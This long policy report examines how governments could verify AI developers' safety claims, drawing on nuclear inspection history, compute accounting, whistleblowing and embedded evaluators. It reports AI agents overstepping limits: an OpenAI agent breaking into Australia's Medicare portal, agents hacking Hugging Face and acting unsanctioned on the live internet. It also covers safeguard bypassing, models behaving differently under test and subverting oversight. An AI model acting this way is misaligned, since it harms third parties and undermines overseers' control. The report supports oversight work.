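A few successful tests can be enough to show that a model has a capability. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators bypassed the safeguards and obtained usable information from all four in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance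 or compare the products, but its main finding needed only one success per product.

### Tools, refusals and time

The 6% limit applies only to the setup that the agency tested. A better prompt, more attempts or further training might raise the success rate of the same weights, and nobody can list every improvement that an attacker will think of later. An enclave can prove that a test ran as written, even if the test was too weak to measure what the model can do. Scher and Thiergart consider effective testing the harder part of verification because it is a long-term scientific effort, while they regard secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical problems.

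Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose it refuses in 30 of the 50 attempts and tries but fails in the other 20. Only those 20 are evidence of its ability, so the upper limit on its success rate rises from about 6% to 14%. An attacker who bypasses the refusals, or steals the weights and trains the refusals away, would have a model that tries every time. The agency should therefore test a version without refusals and ask the developer to count refusals separately from failures. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a version that always tries may not show its full ability.

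In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities of different words. White-box access includes the ability to train the model further. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Even the model's written reasoning can help show whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. Deeper access also gives evaluators more opportunity to leak or misuse what they learn.

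Evaluators need time to build tools for a new model, fix faulty tests and run them again. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If setup takes four days, a tester with five days has one left for measurement, and a tester with 20 has 16.

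After these checks, the developer's claim might read: "In 50 attempts over ten working days, with these tools and no refusals, this version of the model did not break into any of our ten practice networks." This is less reassuring than saying the model "cannot" break into networks, but the agency can check every part of it.

### What testers have disclosed

Some recent publications contain much of this detail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that in a cyber test in July 2026 it switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave models open internet access to imitate what a capable attacker could do. It notes that the public doesn't get models in this form. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, gives the dates (25–28 July) and the scale (122 attempts at two challenges).

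The test also shows that realistic testing carries risks. In 19 instances the AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it aimed at real people and organisations, although the institute knows of no resulting harm. A sealed practice network would have been safer, but it might not have revealed everything a model can do with access to the whole internet. In September the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, that took place in simulations.

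OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its own safety report, shows that published scores can be provisional. OpenAI released the card on 3 September and corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions on 22 September because it had configured the test wrongly. The card warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first tested. It also states that OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, without the finished product's safeguards. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

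Much less is public about the American government's tests. CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and members of Congress began asking why in August. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and this presumably limits how many attempts it can run and how long it can spend on each model. It has some tests that developers have not seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions built with the company Scale AI, which withholds the data so that models can't learn the answers in advance.

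The separate federal review under the June executive order is no easier to examine. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents about it, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

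## Finding models and incidents that were not disclosed

If a developer never mentions a model, a testing agency has to look for other traces of it. Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for decades, and the terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from their work.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about omissions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons are diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such a country gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the list with what they count, weigh and sample. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s, they rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material that the country had reported. But for the next twenty years, inspectors looked almost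 entirely at declared material in declared buildings.

During those years, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne, who later led one of the inspection teams there, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the buildings they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could help make a nuclear weapon. The chronology in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq replied on 18 April 1991 that it had nothing to declare, then sent a list of materials and facilities nine days later.

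The first team quickly found the declared fuel, with Iraqi help. It also found buildings that someone had emptied and then wrecked further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, the electricity supply was far too large for that. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium.

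In June, Iraqi officials refused to let inspectors into the military camp that held the equipment. When the inspectors got in three days later, the equipment was gone. They arrived at the next camp without warning. While officials argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme and declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. The declaration was still incomplete, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and Iraq went on hiding parts of its weapons work.

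Even perfect measurements of the declared fuel would not have revealed the magnets. Inspectors found the programme because they had gained unusual powers of access after the country lost a war, and because other governments shared intelligence with them.

*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Extraction leaves liquid waste, and the composition of both the plutonium and the waste depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Samples from a single batch should therefore match each other and the reactor's history. The samples did not match, and this was the first clue that North Korea might have processed other fuel as well.

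The IAEA could not tell from the mismatch how much plutonium was missing, and said it might be grams or kilograms. To find out, it asked to take samples at two sites it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites and objected that the request relied on information from another country. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general invoked his right to a special inspection, which can go beyond declared locations. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors still had no samples on 1 April, when the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement.

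Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the IAEA has in effect lost the right to special inspections by almost never using it. The agency prefers informal "transparency visits", which let both sides avoid a confrontation but depend on the country's consent. An AI agency could lose an inspection right in the same way if it reserved the right for emergencies, because any use of it would then look like a sign of an emergency. A few routine, unimportant inspections each year would help prevent this.

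South Africa built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh, then dismantled them in secret before its inspection agreement took effect in September 1991. It declared the uranium from them without saying what it had been used for. A year later, the inspectors reported no sign that the uranium inventory was incomplete, and it probably was complete. But they did not know about the bombs until the president announced them in March 1993.

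Inspectors checked whether South Africa had kept back any bomb material by comparing the uranium that had gone into its enrichment plant with what had come out. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that the figures did not match at first. The inspectors went through many thousands of operating records, some covering periods when the plant was shut, and reduced the discrepancy to a level that normal uncertainty could explain. South Africa also let the inspectors into every facility they asked to see, including some not on the government's list.

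Even so, there were gaps. The government had finished destroying most of its classified weapons documents the day before the announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments, because the staff considered it ordinary metal. Kelley, who took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, puts preserving the evidence until someone has analysed it thoroughly first among his six lessons. (The IAEA team itself recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings, since a bomb design is dangerous to keep. It asked South Africa to hold on to the archive records for three months first, in case it had more questions.)

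These cases led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary addition to the standard agreement. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a country that accepts it submits a broader declaration covering its nuclear potential, and the IAEA may question whether the declaration is complete and visit many more places. Some governments had resisted such measures because they did not want inspectors going on "fishing expeditions" or using other countries' intelligence (IAEA Bulletin, 1997).

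Wider access helps inspectors look for undeclared material, but it doesn't let them rule it out quickly. In 2024, 137 countries had both the standard agreement and the protocol in force, and the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, while it continued to check for undeclared material.

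### Accounting for chips

An AI developer could leave out of its declaration a model that only its staff use, an abandoned training run, a later version of a declared model, or an incident. Weights are easier to hide than uranium, because copying a file leaves the original intact. Training a large model is harder to hide, because it takes several months and thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and which someone has to buy, house and power.

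Compute accounting uses this to check a list of models. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

1. Locate the chips. The developer reports where they are, and inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure they stay there.
2. Record their use. Each data centre keeps a registry of the jobs it runs, with the number of chips and hours for each.
3. Check the registry. A verifier runs part of a declared job again, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results.
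4. Reconcile the totals. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, there was no room for a large undeclared run.

For the first step, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. How quickly a chip replies to servers in known places might also show roughly where it is, though a thief who extracted its secret key could fake the reply.

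Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips. Over a 30-day month they provide 10,000 × 720, or 7.2 million, chip-hours. With invented figures, the reconciled account might look like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 4.0 million |
| Training a declared model | 2.2 million |
| Small experiments | 0.5 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 0.3 million |
| Unexplained | 0.2 million |

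If a new frontier model takes 3 million chip-hours to train, the developer cannot have trained one with that month's unexplained chip-hours. It could train one over fifteen months if the same gap appeared each month, so the agency needs to add up the gaps as well as check each one. A later version of an existing model might take only 50,000 chip-hours, so four would fit into one month's gap. Compute accounting is therefore much better at finding large training runs than at finding later versions, even though a short round of further training can add a dangerous ability.

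The developer could also exaggerate how much compute a declared model used. If it reported 2.2 million chip-hours for a model that needed only 1.7 million, it could use the other half a million for something else and the registry would still balance. To detect this, the verifier would have to know how efficiently the job could have run.

Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they describe are not ready and need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. A government dealing with a company on its own territory can probably learn more from ordinary business records. Chip suppliers' invoices, cloud companies' rental bills and electricity records are all produced outside the developer for other purposes, and they should be consistent with one another.

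### Six layers of checks on computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, gives the most detailed plan for combining such methods. It divides verification into two tasks. For declared computing, a verifier has to check how the developer produced its models and whether they have the required properties. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to confirm that known data centres have no unexplained use and that nobody has hidden other data centres or large collections of chips.

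They propose six layers of verification, any of which could in principle do the whole job if fully developed. The table summarises them.

| Layer | How it could reveal an omission | What it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips sign a record of every job, which the owner cannot quietly delete | System software that the owner can't replace unnoticed, and a protected key in each chip | Well-tested security designs that chip makers have adopted, a way to check chips against their designs, and a way to recognise disguised jobs |
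| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared jobs | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a small trusted computer cluster | Suitable taps, the trusted clusters, and a method of proving that the chips ran only the declared job |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate total use, which should match the declared jobs | Sensors in data centres, and trusted chips to run samples again | Sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, estimates of the power a job should use, and tests for faked code or data |
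| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the hidden work | A confidential channel and good reasons to use it | Little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Interviews with staff | Employees' accounts contradict each other or the records | Access to the right people | Reliable ways to tell whether someone is lying |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages or hacking expose it | A capable intelligence service | A way for others to check what it claims to have found |

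The chip layer would give the clearest view, but it relies on the chips that do the work to report on it as well. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protective technologies. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. A signed record of the kind used to match a released model to a tested one also depends on the chips being secure. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance much sooner.

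Using several layers helps if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 40% chance of detecting a hidden training run, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The chance would be lower if the company told only six loyal engineers about the run, because that would make both whistleblowing and interviews less likely to work.

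The plan covers the use of thousands of chips over several months. It excludes smaller projects partly on purpose, because Baker and colleagues worry that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. This scope also means that the technical layers would not find most incidents.

### Inspecting a random sample

An agency with a list of a developer's clusters, or groups of connected chips, won't have the staff to inspect them all. If there are N clusters, k of them conceal something and the agency inspects n at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the k is

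1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every cluster inspected is an innocent one.

If 2 of 100 clusters conceal something and the agency inspects 20, the chance that it misses both is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or about 0.64. It has about a 36% chance of choosing at least one of them. To raise that to 95%, it would have to inspect 78 clusters.

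Inspectors may choose the right cluster and still miss what is concealed there. If they recognise a concealed job only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 36% to about 19%. Repeated inspections raise that chance. If the developer kept concealing something in two clusters all year, four fresh random samples during the year would have an 83% chance of including at least one of those clusters. With inspectors who recognise a concealed job half the time, the chance of exposing one would be 57%.

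A developer that knows inspectors are coming may stop an undisclosed job, which takes only one command, whereas Iraq needed a hundred vehicles to move its magnets. Inspectors therefore need to give short notice and see logs from before their arrival. They should also reserve some visits for clusters that look unusual, such as those that use far more power than their registry entries would explain, as at Tarmiya.

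The formula also assumes that N is correct. If a developer has 101 clusters but lists only 100, the unlisted one can't be in the sample, however many of the others the agency visits.

### What employees can report

An employee who worked on a hidden model can reveal it even if the developer never disclosed it. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably work for verifying a wide range of claims, and both have long precedents. In South Africa, for example, the IAEA reconstructed the history of the nuclear weapons programme partly by interviewing the people who had run it.

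Baker and colleagues argue that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 10% with 5 people, 45% with 30, and over 99% with 300. A large secret training run would be hard to keep quiet because it needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers, but a decision to leave one test result out of a report might involve only three people.

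The employee also needs somewhere to report. Baker and colleagues favour a narrow, non-public channel, so that a report doesn't have to expose trade secrets publicly. A company hotline is the easiest to set up, but reports may go straight to the manager who made the decision. The whistleblower who described OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o reached the public through the press, which is a poor route for classified or dangerous technical details. A named office in the testing agency, with staff who understand the evidence and can receive it securely, would suit most cases better.

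Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's 2025 law on large developers protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself, and requires those developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. Engineers in other roles rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Those laws may not cover an engineer who reports that a developer broke a promise to share test results with a voluntary programme, because breaking it may not be illegal. Contracts can also discourage reporting. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements with its staff deterred employees from going to the authorities.

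A disclosure agreement could fill some of these gaps by having the developer promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach to the agency, and not to enforce a confidentiality clause against them. The agreement would also have to require the developer to tell staff what it promised, because an engineer who has never seen an unpublished agreement can't know that leaving a model off the list breaks it.

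And no employee can report something that nobody at the company has noticed.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of the public ones. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The most detailed account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that the government released on 23 November.

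OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time. It found it while reviewing past agent activity, after its agents had hacked the US company Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* run from the break-in to that email, with roughly 55 days before OpenAI's record of the incident and 29 after it.

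OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A one-line warning in August would have let officials close the hole while OpenAI kept checking, although a false alarm would have wasted their time. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting such incidents, along with six reports. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them, possibly because the framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a slower track.

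The Australian side also had delays. OpenAI wrote to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. One official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the incident without mutual consent. An agreement that requires a developer to notify "the government" should therefore name an office that is staffed at night and specify when the public will be told.

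At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised the company would now notify affected parties immediately, and that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

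OpenAI disclosed the incident late, but it could probably have kept it secret. Services Australia could then search its own server logs for anything the agent had done that the email left out. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and the government said the same in early briefings. The agency's logs make that claim easier to check than most of what developers report. But they would have been of little use for finding the incident, since nobody in Australia knew to look for it.

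None of the methods for tracking chips would have detected the break-in, because the agent was using a small part of OpenAI's computing power for an ordinary test. OpenAI found the incident because it had kept its agents' logs and eventually reviewed them. If it had deleted them after 30 days, a review in August could not have found a break-in from June.

The Australian government is considering mandatory reports of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome them. Suppose the rule gave a company seven days from discovery. OpenAI would have had to report by about 19 August, three weeks earlier than it did, but the rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before that. A company that never searched its logs would discover no incidents, so it would never miss the deadline, whatever the penalty. The rule would therefore also have to set how long developers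 keep their agents' logs and how often they search them. OpenAI said the week before the hearing that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing around 50 petabytes of data.

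## Independent evaluators working inside companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its own logs roughly eight weeks after it happened. An embedded evaluator with permission to search those logs might have found it sooner, without waiting for the company to decide to look. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced programmes of this kind in autumn 2026, but only METR's arrangement at Anthropic clearly fits the definition.

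### What testers outside cannot see

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only the company's own staff use. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but a tester who sees only the model can't judge how people respond to alarms.

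Access to training records also helps evaluators find problems that tests of the finished model could miss. Suppose a model starts hiding its mistakes halfway through training, and the engineers notice and train it to stop. The finished model could look equally honest whether it stopped or learned to hide its mistakes better. An evaluator with saved copies of the model from different points in training (checkpoints) and records of what it did could see when the habit began and test whether any trace of it remains.

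Earlier reviews gave outsiders much less access. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, its nonpublic evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Because Anthropic supplied all of this, METR could check what it received more easily than it could notice what was missing. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

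The main advantage of working inside a company is probably that evaluators hear about things they didn't know to ask for. For example, someone might mention a strange result at lunch, or a message in the company chat might refer to a model that no document lists. Embedding evaluators is therefore one of the few practical ways to look for omissions that don't show up in chip counts. Because evaluators learn these things informally, rules on who may talk to whom are unusually important.

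### Six METR staff at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

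METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If Anthropic had METR remove three pages about a security failure on the grounds that they were customer data, METR could write that it considered that label wrong. Readers would then know that METR and Anthropic disagreed about the removal, though not what had failed.

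Published accounts differ slightly on what METR can see. According to NDTV, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. CNA, also carrying Reuters, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as subjects for redaction. The difference matters most for architecture, because a team can draw on design details it isn't allowed to print, but has to leave a gap in its reasoning if it never saw them.

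Anthropic did not offer these terms at first. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposal, in which it asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

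METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the middle tier, evaluators get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
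- In the top tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

The tiers let Anthropic try out an evaluator before giving it more rights, and the company says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. But "Anthropic works with independent evaluators" could describe any of the three tiers, so a government that relies on an evaluator's report needs to know which tier that evaluator was in.

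Six people is also a small team for such a large company. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of internal documents. He is commenting from outside, and METR's staff can choose where to look. But if, to use invented figures, each person could properly review five training runs a year and the company carried out 300 that deserved attention, the team would cover a tenth of them.

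### What OpenAI pledged and what it signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's commitment the same day by pledging that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. The phrase does not specify which kind of employee, and a recruiter sees very different things from someone on the team that trains the largest models. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is therefore more useful.

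On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needed.

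Apollo Research plans to send six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI and Apollo agreed to examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the conditions for a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

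The table compares these two pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk teams | Selected models, data and records, tied to the agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| More access on request | Less needed, since the starting point is broad | OpenAI may refuse on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI decides; Transluce reports what it asked for and got |
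| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Not mentioned in Transluce's announcement |
| Publication | No approval needed | Independent conclusions, but restrictions on what staff said | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | A few narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, though not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

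UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the three grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad. That promise is valuable but hard to check, because a damaging file about training methods usually also contains intellectual property, and only OpenAI would know why it withheld the file.

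The strictest rule concerns what employees tell Apollo. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If OpenAI attested to this at Apollo's request, Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo would have to find the gap in the monitoring records, provided its agreed access covered them. If it couldn't, it could publish only that OpenAI had declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

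A reasonable case for the rule is that an engineer can misremember and a company shouldn't have to answer for gossip. But no published account of METR's terms at Anthropic mentions such a rule, and evaluators could simply label hearsay as hearsay. Careful readers can learn something from a refusal to attest, though OpenAI might also refuse for harmless reasons.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks). METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and the records of OpenAI's monitors. This access is quite deep but limited to a single training run. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI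 have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is glad that OpenAI will get the help, but debugging a training run is a different job from judging whether the run was safe.

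### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. She asked people to imagine an employee who may discuss company business only with approved colleagues (NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

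Her objection is strongest on blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had named protection against blind spots as a benefit of outside assessments. A company that chooses which staff its assessors meet will tend to choose people who share its view of where the risks are, even when acting in good faith.

OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for turning informal information into official statements. A few years ago, an outsider would have found it hard to imagine getting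 access to unreleased models and raw training records, and no law forced OpenAI to give it.

The programme still isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI linked the programme to its White House Accord commitments, under which companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention the September pledge, and he hopes the pilots will be a bridge to fuller access. The pledge set no deadline after which an outsider could call it broken, so the fairest description is that OpenAI has not kept it yet.

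In early December a dispute also began over the narrower terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". That interpretation would rule out most of the work Apollo had announced, because three of its four claims concern things other than how training rewarded a model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also describes a memo in which Nightingale judged the offered access insufficient to assess Apollo's claims.

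Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had described its list of models, records and monitoring systems as access for the first stage of Apollo's assessment, and the two sides may never have agreed on how much of each item the words "selected" and "relevant" covered. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the agreement. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a good argument for putting that right in every such contract.

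The public also doesn't know the terms for ending a pilot early. Transluce's detailed list of terms doesn't mention them, though disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The pilots are so short that OpenAI hardly needs a right to terminate. Transluce will finish in mid-January, and the two sides intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still undecided. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report around the time that OpenAI decides what Transluce may see next.

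### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work required.

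*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports competing accounts of the firings. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. She still warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

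OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including several clear violations of its information policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and has not disclosed what the violations were. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any foul play in their communication with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

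Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR, but he might still have sent it something that company rules did not allow. OpenAI might also have enforced a rule against him that it would have ignored for someone else. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the evidence, and OpenAI may have legitimate reasons not to publish it, such as the privacy of former staff. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, so the former employees' worst fear did not come true. The agreement's narrow scope is consistent with their second fear, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

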